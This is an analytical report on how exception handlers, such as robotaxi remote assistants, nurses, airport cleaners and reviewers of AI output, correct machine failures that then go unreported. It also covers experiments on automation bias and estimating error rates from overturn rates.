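# Frontline exception handlers and the detection of AI failures

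## How a machine's failure can be fixed without being recorded

Automated systems that work among the public, such as driverless taxis, content filters and hospital software, usually depend on people who step in when the software cannot handle a case reliably. An *exception* is a case that an automated system cannot handle, handles wrongly, or passes to a person because its confidence is low. An *exception handler* is a worker whose job includes resolving exceptions while the system is in use. Resolving exceptions is nearly all that a robotaxi company's remote assistants do, while nurses and cleaners do it alongside many other duties. A *correction* is any act by which the handler changes, replaces or completes what the system did.

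Corrections keep the service going, and each one is also evidence about the machine. If driverless cars need help at the same kind of roadworks every day, the engineers would presumably want to know, and the agency that licensed the cars might too. But they will find out only if somebody records the corrections, sorts them, adds them up and sends the results on.

### From the car to the regulator

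In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven developers of driverless vehicles how their remote staff work. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, answered for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and the other six companies sent their own letters. Motional's letter describes a routine case. A robotaxi reaches a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls. The software detects this, stops the car safely and sends a request with a proposed plan to the company's center in Las Vegas. An agent there approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked stretch. The software checks that the path is safe at that moment, and the car drives on.

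This is remote assistance, which California's Department of Motor Vehicles distinguishes from remote driving. Its *Order to Adopt*, the driverless-car rules it adopted in April 2026, defines a remote assistant as a person outside the driver's seat who can give the vehicle "information or advice" so that it can continue a trip when it cannot manage a situation. The assistant can also give the vehicle new goals or tasks, but does not drive it. A remote driver does some or all of the driving from a distance in real time, including braking, steering and acceleration. The agent in Las Vegas is an assistant because the software does the driving throughout.

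Suppose the whole episode took a minute and nobody outside the company noticed. If the software should have handled those traffic controls alone, this was an *absorbed failure*, meaning a system failure that a person fixes before it causes harm that others would notice or have to report. It was probably not a *near miss*, because a car standing still in a pick-up bay endangers no one. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, by luck or because someone stepped in. If an agent had cancelled a path that crossed in front of a cyclist, the event would have been both. If a car takes a bad path when the road happens to be empty, that is a near miss but not an absorbed failure, because nobody fixed it.

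The first risk is that the record itself goes missing, but in this case that risk is small. Waymo states in its letter that it logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle, Tesla logs all remote actions, and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, writes its agents' proposals into the vehicle's log and opens tickets for review. However, once a session ends, May Mobility does not keep the raw data that the vehicle streamed to the agent, though it does record the agent's screen. It also deletes logs when their retention period ends, so they will not contain a pattern that takes longer than that to appear.

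A log of what the agent did does not explain why the car needed help. "Agent approved path" records the correction but not the failure. Much of the review that the companies describe focuses on the worker. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time. May Mobility searches its database for sessions that an agent could have handled better, then turns the event into a training simulation, counsels the agent and, if the trouble persists, dismisses them. Tesla audits selected sessions every week. Part of this emphasis comes from the senator's questions, which were about staff performance, and Interiano does mention that Aurora reviews recorded sessions to improve the product. Still, a search for human error will tend to miss sessions in which the agent answered quickly and well, and those sessions may be the clearest evidence of a gap in the software.

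Someone then has to group similar requests. An engineer can learn very little from one request at a blocked lane, but four hundred of them suggest a fault in the design. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles. After the company improved the software's lane changes and avoidance maneuvers, the figure was about 6%. These are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether the total fell, but Motional must have classified its requests by cause to calculate them. Where no one does this, each correction remains a *first-order fix*, a repair that lets work continue but leaves the cause of the problem in place, so the next car stops at the same spot.

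Finally, most corrections go unrecorded outside the company because it has no duty to report them. California's category of *vehicle immobilization*, for instance, covers a driverless vehicle stuck in a travel lane only when someone must retrieve it or a person must drive it, on the spot or remotely. By that wording, a stop that ends with a remote assistant's advice does not count. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven replies, every company refused to disclose how often its remote staff intervene. Waymo wrote in its letter that it has detailed internal metrics on how often its cars request help, by city and time of day, but declined to share them.

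### Who notices first

The robotaxi in the pick-up area is the favorable case because its software sent a request for help. A queue has to assign the request to someone, and the answer has to travel back to the car, so the exchange leaves a digital trace even if nobody means to keep one. Creating the trace takes no effort from the worker and does not depend on whether the worker thinks something went wrong.

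When a worker notices an error unprompted, by contrast, the software has either missed the problem or classified its own output as sound, so there is no message to save. If a support agent sees that a chatbot has quoted the wrong refund and pays the right amount, the only trace is a payment that looks like any other. Some unprompted corrections do leave a usable record, as when a moderator reverses an automated decision inside the tool that made it, but this depends on the tool's design. Otherwise, the worker has to stop and write a report. At Aurora, staff can raise potential problems through a safety concern program, and the company tracks each one until it is resolved. The program captures only problems that a worker recognizes as safety concerns and has time to submit.

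California's definition of a remote assistant includes a person who alerts the vehicle's software that it needs to fall back to a safe stop, which allows for an assistant who notices a problem unprompted. In practice, the job often leaves no opportunity to do so. Waymo's agents answer requests, typically within seconds, and return to a general pool rather than watching vehicles for mistakes. Tesla's connect to a vehicle only when internal software assigns them one. This may be a reasonable way to organize the work, and it spares people from watching a machine that is nearly always right, which is dull and error-prone. But when a car makes a mistake without triggering a request for help, the people in a position to notice are riders, police officers, field crews and other road users, who have no access to the company's log. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus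 Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice from the federal crash investigator, credits the Austin school district with reporting Waymo cars that passed its stopped buses.

Sometimes a worker gets involved only after the failure, to clean up. When a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, a remote agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, NTSB investigators found. An event that serious is well documented. Smaller clean-ups leave few records, usually in a system unconnected to the machine. A cleaner mops the strip that a floor robot missed, and the only record is a completed shift. A nurse corrects a line in an automatically drafted note, and the chart shows the corrected line. Some time has also passed by then, and the worker may not know that a machine caused the problem.

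### A thousand failures

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly these losses compound. Suppose a company's automated vehicles fail 1,000 times in a month, and its workers correct every failure, some at the vehicle's request, some unprompted and some after the fact.

| Step | Share lost at this step | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| Workers correct the failures | none | 1,000 |
| The correction enters a log | 30% | 700 |
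| The log entry gives a cause | 40% | 420 |
| An analyst counts it with similar cases | 50% | 210 |
| The event falls under a duty to report | 90% | 21 |

The regulator sees 21 of the 1,000 failures, even though no one has hidden anything. The engineers have 210 usable cases, since they do not have to wait for a legal duty to report. If the company logged every correction and changed nothing else, the engineers would have 300 cases and the regulator 30. If it instead logged no more corrections than before but noted a cause in every entry, the engineers would have 350. Neither change would make much difference to the regulator, but if the duty to report covered half of the 210 cases instead of a tenth, the regulator would see 105.

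The chain in this example describes ordinary failures better than it describes the worst ones. Police attend a serious crash, and the company has to report it whether or not an analyst has grouped it with others.

Suppose the company has to report only stops that last beyond some time limit, and it hires more agents. They answer faster, and the share of the 210 counted cases that run over the limit falls from one in ten to one in thirty. The regulator receives 7 reports instead of 21, but the vehicles still fail 1,000 times a month. The drop benefits the motorists who would have been waiting behind the other 14 cars, and a regulator concerned only with blocked streets could fairly welcome it, but it is not a sign of better software. The number of reports is the number of failures multiplied by four shares, and of these five quantities only the number of failures describes the machine alone.

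A software problem that handlers routinely cover for can become public when there are too few handlers to keep up. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic signals out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but may first ask a person to confirm. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and in some cases the late answers added to the congestion. Waymo reports that the same procedure had worked well during smaller outages. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of agents on duty worldwide at about 70 at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

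### Corrections without a failure

Those requests were not necessarily failures. Waymo set up the confirmation checks early in its deployment, "out of an abundance of caution", so a car that can cross a dark junction unaided but checks first is doing what its designers intended. Waymo also told the senator in its letter that cars send requests even when they could confidently proceed, and that the software resolves the vast majority of them before an agent replies. Such requests can still point to something worth changing. After the outage, Waymo began supplying its cars with information about regional power cuts so that they could cross such junctions more decisively.

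From this Waymo concludes that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how its system performs. That seems right, but it is much less convincing as a reason to publish nothing. In the same answer, Waymo cites a falling rate of requests per mile as evidence that its software is improving, and later in the letter it objects that disclosure would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress. A figure that reveals so much to competitors should also be useful to a regulator. A count that separates the requests a car needed from those it could have done without would help.

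California used to require companies testing vehicles with a human driver to report every deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. The 2026 rules drop that requirement because, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report a takeover only when the test driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. There is a good argument for the change, since the old count made a company with cautious test drivers look worse than one whose drivers let the car run on. But somebody at the company now has to decide, before any report exists, whether the driver was being careful or the system had failed. If the company wrongly classes a takeover as caution, the DMV will not learn of it under this requirement.

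## Field studies of workers who repair automated systems

When a machine does not signal that it needs help, other people usually learn of its failure only if the worker who fixes it reports it. The most careful count of how often workers report failures comes from hospital wards, where the failures counted had little to do with software.

### The missing linen

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don’t Learn from Failures*, drew on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, and on later interviews with twelve nurses at seven of them. They counted a problem when something a nurse needed was missing, late or broken, or when something interfered with a task. They counted an error when someone did a task wrongly or did an unnecessary one, and information already in the hospital could have prevented it. They saw 166 problems and 28 errors, or about one failure every 75 minutes.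 Coping with avoidable failures took an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift.

One night, for example, a nurse on a cancer ward ran out of clean linen, walked to another unit and took some from its stock, including extra sets for colleagues. This first-order fix took a few minutes, cost almost nothing, and gave the patients clean beds. But the people who supplied the linen did not learn that the ward had run out, and the other unit was left several sets short.

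For 93% of the problems, the nurses got what the patient needed and went back to work without telling anyone or looking into the cause. In the other 7%, roughly a dozen cases, they did something more. Because nurses have so little spare time, Tucker and Edmondson counted any act that drew attention to the problem, even a word to a manager. In one of these cases, an inexperienced intensive-care nurse moved a sleeping two-year-old to the cancer ward and left the child on a specialized intensive-care bed. Instead of simply returning the bed when the intensive-care unit asked for it, the ward nurse called the unit's manager, began by saying "I don't want to get anyone in trouble," and explained the mistake so that the other nurse would not repeat it.

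Later accounts have misreported the figure. *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, an article in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, reports that 93% of all nurses took the quick fix. In a group of 26, that would mean only two ever did anything else. The original percentages are shares of problems, so the same nurse could have taken the quick fix for one problem and done something else for another. The magazine also cites a 2001 write-up of Tucker's research, in which only one instance led anyone to change the system to make the problem less frequent.

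The nine hospitals are not a representative sample. Tucker and Edmondson chose eight for their reputation for nursing, and spent a third of their hours in the intensive-care unit of the ninth, a small community hospital. They found much the same pattern everywhere. It is hard to tell which way the selection biases the result, because staff on an excellent ward might report more problems, or might cope so well that nobody else hears of them. The method also favors failures that are obvious at the time, because an observer who follows a nurse will mostly see what the nurse sees. A nurse knows at once that the linen has run out but may never learn that a chart is wrong. So if the 7% figure applies to automated systems at all, it applies better to robots that stall than to software whose errors go unnoticed.

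Exception handlers are in a similar position to the nurses. In 91% of the nurses' problems, information or material had failed to reach them properly from somewhere else, so the person who could remove the cause often worked in another department. Exception handlers may be even further from that person, since the people who can change the machine often work for another company.

### Mopping up after the robot

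Sarah Fox of Carnegie Mellon University and several colleagues have studied workers who repair automated systems at an American airport and a recycling plant. In *Patchwork*, they give that name to the human labor that fills the gap between what an AI system is supposed to do and what it does.

*Stories from the Frontline* (Kang and Fox, 2022) examines an airport that in March 2020 began using self-driving floor scrubbers fitted with ultraviolet lights for disinfection. Kang and Fox call the manufacturer Northfield Robotics. The airport paid nothing for its four robots. In return, the company could test early software and new hardware there before a wider release, so it had good reason to want to know what went wrong, and failures should have reached its engineers. Kang and Fox observed the airport over 20 months and interviewed managers, administrators and the manufacturer's staff. They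 also held two half-hour workshops with a total of sixteen cleaners and accompanied two employees for half a day each.

The cleaners said the robots halted, spilled water or jerked on the spot every day, often because passengers came too close or a new sign stood on the mapped route. The airport's managers worry a lot about people slipping, so the cleaners had to mop up spills quickly, and each spill they dried before anyone fell was an absorbed failure. They had also seen near misses, including one in which a robot almost hit a passenger who had stopped to look at a phone.

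Some of this did reach the maker. The robots usually alerted Northfield's technician when they malfunctioned, and the cleaning staff sent messages too. Most cleaners could only radio a supervisor, because the company had trained just one or two shift managers. Even the best trained of these, whom Kang and Fox call Antoni, circled five of the fourteen tasks on the airport's maintenance checklist as things nobody had taught him. Antoni rarely met the technician, who visited on his days off, so he parked each faulty robot in a corner of the storage closet and laid an unused scrubber over the part that needed attention. If the scrubber had moved, he knew someone had come to look.

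Antoni and a fellow manager showed the researchers where robots had hit a concession stand, torn the corners of some rubber mats, almost entered a shop and narrowly missed a restaurant's bar stools. They believed that all of this had followed remote software updates. That information is much more useful than a notification that a robot has stopped, but they may have been wrong. They could not check because Northfield did not tell them when it changed the software, and the engineers who knew the dates presumably had no record of the damage.

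Spektor, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), who wrote about the same two sites, quote a maintenance supervisor at the airport who had a theory about the puddles that an engineer could test. The supervisor thought the software sent the robot through many needless turns, and that the squeegee lost tension as it went round in circles and left water behind. Northfield's technician, however, told Kang and Fox that the biggest challenge was "getting people accustomed to the equipment". A fault report does little good if the person who receives it concludes that the customer has not adapted yet.

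The staff had also found that a robot got around the airport with less trouble if they emptied its water tank and took off its scrubbers, leaving only the ultraviolet light working. The robots record their own movements, and those data would presumably show such a run as a finished route with no fault, even though the robot had not washed the floor. If so, the workaround kept the failure out of the data where the maker would have looked for it.

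At the recycling plant, reports of problems seem not to have gone as far. Moody College of Communication's *Inside Recycling Facilities and the Robots That "Run" Them*, a 2023 article from the University of Texas, describes two robots that pick out valuable plastics by suction. Two of Fox's co-researchers, Samantha Shorey and Dominique Montiel Valle, spent dozens of hours at the plant, and Montiel Valle went weekly to talk to the sorters. Nearly all the sorters who worked beside the robots were Latina women. One of them had to stand next to the robots' cage almost all the time to collect what the robots dropped or missed. The women had worked out a routine of checking the robots every ten minutes and had made their own tools to free trash stuck elsewhere in the machinery. Executives came once a month to admire the robots, but the women reported problems to their supervisors and the plant's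 repair team.

When a robot arm jammed, the sorters did its work by hand to keep the system from shutting down, according to Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025), a newsletter essay by a member of the patchwork team. Spektor and colleagues found that the plant still ran about one extra day a month to make up for time lost to machine problems, though this figure seems to cover all the machinery and not only the robots.

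Buyers can learn from costs like these that a machine is not good enough, even if no worker reports a jam. Haldankar's study of AI in recycling plants, listed by the US standards institute NIST, found the industry moving away from robotic arms because of their limited speed, reliability and grip, and toward AI that only detects what is there. But such costs don't show which part to fix, and they create pressure for change only where failures cost the owner money. One airport cleaner said the robots added ten minutes to the daily routine, but the employer was already paying for that time.

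### Correcting words

The evidence on people who correct language software is thinner. Roosevelt Forward gives two examples from research on AI and government workers. Public employees help frustrated members of the public when a chatbot can't answer their questions. They also catch mistranslations in applications for permits and benefits, and their knowledge is then used to improve the models. The essay gives no counts for either, but the two kinds of repair may differ in how much they help developers. A corrected translation is close to what a developer needs because it pairs the wrong text with the right one. When a clerk calms a caller and answers the question, nobody has an example of what the chatbot should have said unless the clerk writes it up.

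Kawakami (2026), in *AI Failure Loops in devalued work*, looks at school teaching, social work and home health care, and argues that AI systems in such fields are often based on too simple a picture of the job. If that is right, developers will probably build systems that cannot handle the job, and then see little reason to ask the workers what went wrong.

### The nurses who made Sepsis Watch work

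At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, the workers' experience did reach the developers. Sepsis is a deadly but treatable complication of infection that doctors often struggle to recognize early. Duke built a machine-learning tool, Sepsis Watch, that reassessed emergency patients every five minutes. DIHI's *Sepsis Watch™*, an account from the Duke institute behind the project, describes the six-month pilot that began in November 2018. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team monitored the app and contacted the emergency physician in charge if a patient met the criteria for sepsis or was at high risk. If the physician diagnosed sepsis, the nurse moved the patient to a treatment list in the app and helped make sure that the steps due within three and six hours took place.

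*Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins's study of the tool's introduction, found that these nurses did most of the work of fitting it into the hospital. According to Royer's (2020) summary of the study, the calls were awkward because the app could flag that a patient was at risk but not why, the nurses had not seen the patients, and they were now bringing possible diagnoses to doctors who outranked them. Some doctors complained that the tool interfered with their professional judgment. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes how the nurses had to learn to present a risk score to a busy physician, using what they knew of the team's schedules.

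Unlike the airport's cleaners, the nurses could report what they learned to the people running the pilot. They and the emergency physicians sat in on the committee that steered it, and in February 2019, three months in, the team updated the app in response to feedback. This account comes from the developers, and Elish and Watkins still considered much of the nurses' work hidden and undervalued. Sandhu (2020) also interviewed 15 emergency physicians and rapid response nurses about what affected how the tool fit into their work. Duke had another advantage over the airport, because the developers and the users belonged to the same organization. Sendak, of the Duke institute, calls successful uses of machine learning in routine care "exceedingly rare".

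The nurses' work also made it harder to judge the tool. DIHI reports that during the pilot the hospital's record of completing the three-hour steps was twice as good as its average over the previous two years. Royer writes that Elish and Watkins wondered whether care improved because of the app's alerts or because the nurses' calls kept the doctors thinking about sepsis. A hospital that bought the app but left out the nurses might get much worse results.

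### Why workers say nothing

These studies provide better evidence of why workers stay silent about failures than of how often they do. Several of the reasons appear in very different workplaces, but only Tucker and Edmondson counted failures and responses, and they did so on wards chosen for their excellence. The researchers at the airport and the recycling plant chose sites where they expected to find hidden work, and they describe it without giving a rate. Observers also can't count mistakes that everyone present overlooked. The studies therefore can't be used to estimate what share of machine failures workers fix themselves, or how many of those then go unreported.

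Lack of time is the best-documented reason that workers don't pursue the causes of problems. Nine out of ten nurses whom Tucker and Edmondson watched for a full shift worked unpaid afterwards, for 45 minutes on average. Once nurses have met each patient's needs, Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002), "there's nothing left over". At the airport, the pandemic cut the cleaning staff from 79 to about ten, and even after rehiring began, each cleaner had two or three extra tasks. Tucker and Edmondson point out that quick fixes make the lack of time worse. A quick fix takes time that the nurse might have spent on the cause, so the problem comes back and takes more time. Eventually this exhausts nurses, which makes them even less likely to pursue causes.

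Speed targets should make this worse, although none of these studies separates their effect from that of understaffing. The cleaners had to complete four rounds of their route each shift, and explaining a spill takes longer than mopping it up. Tucker and Edmondson likewise blame tight staffing on hospital wards, which leaves no one any spare time.

Pride in coping is less obvious and may be the hardest to change. Seven out of nine nurses said they felt gratified when they found a way around an obstacle, and the recycling sorters were proud of their work with the robots. In the interviews, 70% of the nurses also said they believed their manager expected them to get through the day's disruptions alone, and one imagined the manager's answer to a small problem as "Solve it yourself." According to the Harvard Gazette, the most experienced nurses were especially good at working around problems,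 so the workers who know most about what goes wrong may be the least likely to report it.

Fear of blame can affect whom workers ask for help. For 42% of the problems, nurses went to someone they were close to rather than to the person best placed to correct the cause, which protected their reputation for competence. But Tucker and Edmondson also observe that a missing supply carries less stigma than a mistake. The same is probably true of a machine's failure, since it is not the worker's fault, unless the worker broke a rule to correct it. For example, a worker who took the scrubbers off a robot to keep it moving cannot easily report the fault without revealing that they removed them.

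Workers often also have no form to fill in. In the same interview, Tucker said that the hospitals had no mechanism for learning from individual failures. A cleaner's radio call brings a supervisor, but unless the supervisor writes it down, no one can later count the calls or compare their dates with those of software updates.

Workers who do speak up may hear nothing back. "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying," one nurse said of colleagues who used to suggest changes. Antoni's scrubber on the broken robot was still reporting faults but had given up expecting an answer. In Tucker and Edmondson's model, workers are more likely to report again after a visible improvement and less likely to after being ignored. Sepsis Watch fits the first part of this model, but Duke and the airport differ in so many other ways that the comparison does not prove the updates kept the nurses speaking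 up.

### Coping that is not failure

Resilience engineering, a school of thought that Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and others founded in the 2000s, starts from the observation that no design or procedure fits every situation. People constantly adjust to fill the gaps, and on this view their adjustments are a large part of why complicated systems work. Some safety researchers would therefore object to treating every adjustment as evidence that the machine failed. Logging each one as a failure would misdescribe skilled work, and it could do harm if managers reacted by forbidding the adjustments. Tuukka Lehtiniemi and Heta Tarkkala, editors of a special issue of Science & Technology Studies (2025), describe a related idea, that breakdown is the normal state of the world and constant repair is how things move forward. They also note that when people maintain something well, it looks as if nothing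 interesting has happened.

One of the studies in that issue supports the objection. Alastalo and Lehto (2025), in *Frictions in Automating Routine Data Work*, observed a software robot that performs one small step of checking data in Finnish primary care. Its breakdowns were fairly minor, but it constantly needed human help, and only one of the four causes they identify was technical. Better code alone would not have removed the other three, which were laws and national guidelines, cost-cutting, and the complexity and hierarchy of the organization.

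A ride service in South Korea is a good test of the objection because its software mostly did what its designers intended. In *Frontstage Mediation Work*, Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 drivers in two cities, for 40 to 60 minutes each. The drivers work for Shucle, a Hyundai service in which several passengers share a vehicle. Software decides who rides together, which route the driver takes and the order in which passengers get out. A detour that is efficient for the whole group can annoy a passenger already on board, so drivers watch for trouble in the mirror, apologize, explain the route without knowing the software's reasons, and sometimes take a different one.

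The resilience engineers are right about the detours. A shared ride has to go out of its way for somebody, so even a perfect algorithm would irritate people. The detours are therefore not failures, and explaining them kindly is part of a driver's job.

One driver described apologizing whenever the estimated arrival time gets later. Sohn and colleagues treat such delays as the result of valid decisions, and a new passenger can indeed make everyone late. But if the estimates are regularly too early, the software could be making better ones, and the driver's apology helps hide an error. Another driver admitted to speeding to make up for accumulated delays, which was dangerous whether or not the schedule was at fault.

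The company cannot easily tell these cases apart. Its logs may show that a driver left the route, but not whether it was because of a passenger's request, a bad instruction or hurry, and any of these could look like disobedience. So even if most adaptation is not failure, someone still has to ask the driver why. Repetition is also a clue, because fetching linen from the next unit once is resourceful, but if staff have done it ten times, the hospital has a supply problem. Tucker and Edmondson estimate that such workarounds cost a 200-bed hospital $256,000 a year in nurses' time, which would pay for many investigations into causes, though hardly for one into every small shortage.

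Sohn and colleagues do not want companies to turn the drivers' work into another set of metrics, because they worry about surveillance. The worry is partly practical, since drivers have good reason not to explain a shortcut if they expect the explanation to get it counted as a violation.

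## Experiments on how well people catch machine errors

Unlike observers in the field, experimenters can count the errors that everyone overlooks, because they put the errors there themselves.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming jobs each and an AI agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two of the jobs. In two others it was wrong and failed an automatic check, which came with a comment exposing the problem. In the last two it was wrong but passed the check. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but in the 71 usable results where faulty code had passed, participants fixed the defect only 28 times. They handed over faulty code in the other 43, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in it at four or five out of five.

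Participants spent nearly 11 minutes on the tasks where they found the silent defect and just under 6 on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. They fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. Self-described beginners in the programming language fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. Misplaced confidence matters most for anyone who relies on staff reports, because workers who are sure the output was fine won't report a problem.

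Better displays may not help people judge an AI's work more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident in their decisions, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Going along with the machine

*Automation bias* is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount the evidence against it. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran an early experiment with 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), students with an automated aid responded far less reliably than those with only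 the instruments. But *Automation*, a NASA report on this line of research, found that people with an aid did modestly better on the events where the aid made no error.

Experienced people catch more machine errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The figures for inexperienced radiologists were 80% and 20%.

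Physicians trained in the weaknesses of AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases for half of the physicians, and this group's diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot, so the group's average presumably includes some who never saw the bad advice.

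Reviewers can miss many of a machine's errors and still be more accurate with its help than without it. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers agreed with the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality, yet a standard measure of their overall accuracy rose from 69% without the AI to 90% with it.

People also do not always defer to the machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists check mammograms from 220 women after a first reading by either an AI or a colleague. The radiologists could see the first reader's marks. Counting each breast separately, there were 1,760 double readings. The first reading was wrong in 446 of these, and the second reader corrected 213 (48%). Second readers also reversed 68 of the 1,314 correct first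 readings (about 5%). Their odds of correcting an equally wrong first reading were roughly twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a colleague. This may be partly because many of the AI's errors were easy to catch. It often marked harmless calcium deposits, which radiologists are used to dismissing.

They corrected 49% of the false alarms but only 38% of the missed cancers, though with just 52 missed cancers, chance could explain that gap. *For the record*, a 2026 review, describes a similar difficulty with drafted medical notes. It reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. A nurse has to remember an allergy to notice that it is missing, whereas a wrong dose is visible on the page.

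In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse-gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong. The other half also had to type in the right one, and they rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference, nor did it matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. People with a favorable view of AI let more errors through. The effect of the extra typing was small, but it suggests that requiring staff to log a cause with every correction gives them a reason to let doubtful decisions stand.

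### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. This is the *low-prevalence effect*, which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first examined in 2005. When they cut the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

The effect seems to hold for experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read in that period had cancer, and they missed 15 of the 50 added cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. The two settings also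 differed in other ways, but one would expect radiologists to try harder in the clinic, where they believe the patients are real.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not reliably change. Small studies reported the biggest shifts, so the true average is probably lower. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. A simpler cause, drifting attention, may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) blame it for missed rare targets in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on tests with 60 people.

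For an exception handler, the rare target is the machine's mistake. If the effect carries over from images to decisions, exception handlers will miss a larger share of the machine's errors as it improves. The higher miss rate would rarely cancel the improvement. In the mammogram study, cancers were 50 times rarer in the clinic than in the test sitting, but the share missed was only two and a half times higher. At those rates, readers would miss 60 cancers per 1,000 images in the test sitting and 3 per 1,000 in the clinic. The more serious problem is that an employer who tests reviewers on a batch full of errors will overestimate how well they catch errors on the job.

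An obvious failure may make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Dissanayake's participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, and 1 of 11 when one correct job came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and visible failures did not improve detection over the experiment as a whole.

### Judging a road from an office

Remote staff have the added problems of delay and a limited view. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) explains that remote drivers cannot feel the road, which makes it hard to judge speed, acceleration and slope. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) draws on recorded drives in Las Vegas and finds that delay and the lack of physical feedback affect how drivers perceive and control the vehicle. Cummings and colleagues, cited in *Introducing ROADS* (2025),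 conclude that it would be unsafe to expect a remote person to take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds. That limits remote takeover to vehicles that have already pulled over or are traveling below about 10 miles per hour.

*Introducing ROADS* argues that remote assistance suffers less than remote driving, since the vehicle keeps control of its own speed and brakes. The argument is convincing for delay but less so for a partial view, because an assistant who approves a path while a parked van blocks the camera can be wrong however fast the connection is. Research on remote driving mostly concerns control of the vehicle, and how well a driver steers gives an employer little evidence of whether an assistant would reject a bad plan. This matters in practice, as when a remote assistant gave a Waymo car in Austin a wrong answer.

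### What an overturn rate can hide

A company that logs its reviewers' decisions can easily calculate an *overturn rate*, the share of machine decisions seen by a reviewer that the reviewer reverses. It is tempting to treat this as the machine's error rate. To see what it really measures, let p be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, s the chance that a reviewer overturns a wrong decision, and f the chance that a reviewer overturns a right one. The overturn rate q then has two parts, the errors caught and the correct decisions reversed by mistake:

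q = ps + (1 − p)f

Rearranging gives the true error rate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

This correction is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and epidemiologists have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI models that grade other models' answers, and the algebra is the same when people do the grading.

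Sossavi's mammograms are a good check on the formula because the correct answers are known. Second readers reversed 16% of first readings. They reversed 48% of the wrong readings (s) and 5% of the correct ones (f). The formula gives an error rate of 25%, which matches the first readers' actual error rate. The overturn rate alone would have understated the error rate by more than a third.

Suppose that reviewers overturn 5% of a system's decisions overall and 2% of its correct ones. If they catch 70% of the errors, the system's true error rate is 0.03 / 0.68, or about 4.4%. If they catch 40%, it is 0.03 / 0.38, or about 7.9%. The same company could move from the first case to the second over a year as its reviewers came to trust the system. The table shows 10,000 decisions in each case.

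| | Reviewers catch 70% | Reviewers catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the machine | 441 | 789 |
| Wrong decisions overturned | 309 | 316 |
| Right decisions overturned | 191 | 184 |
| Total overturned | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong decisions that get through | 132 | 473 |

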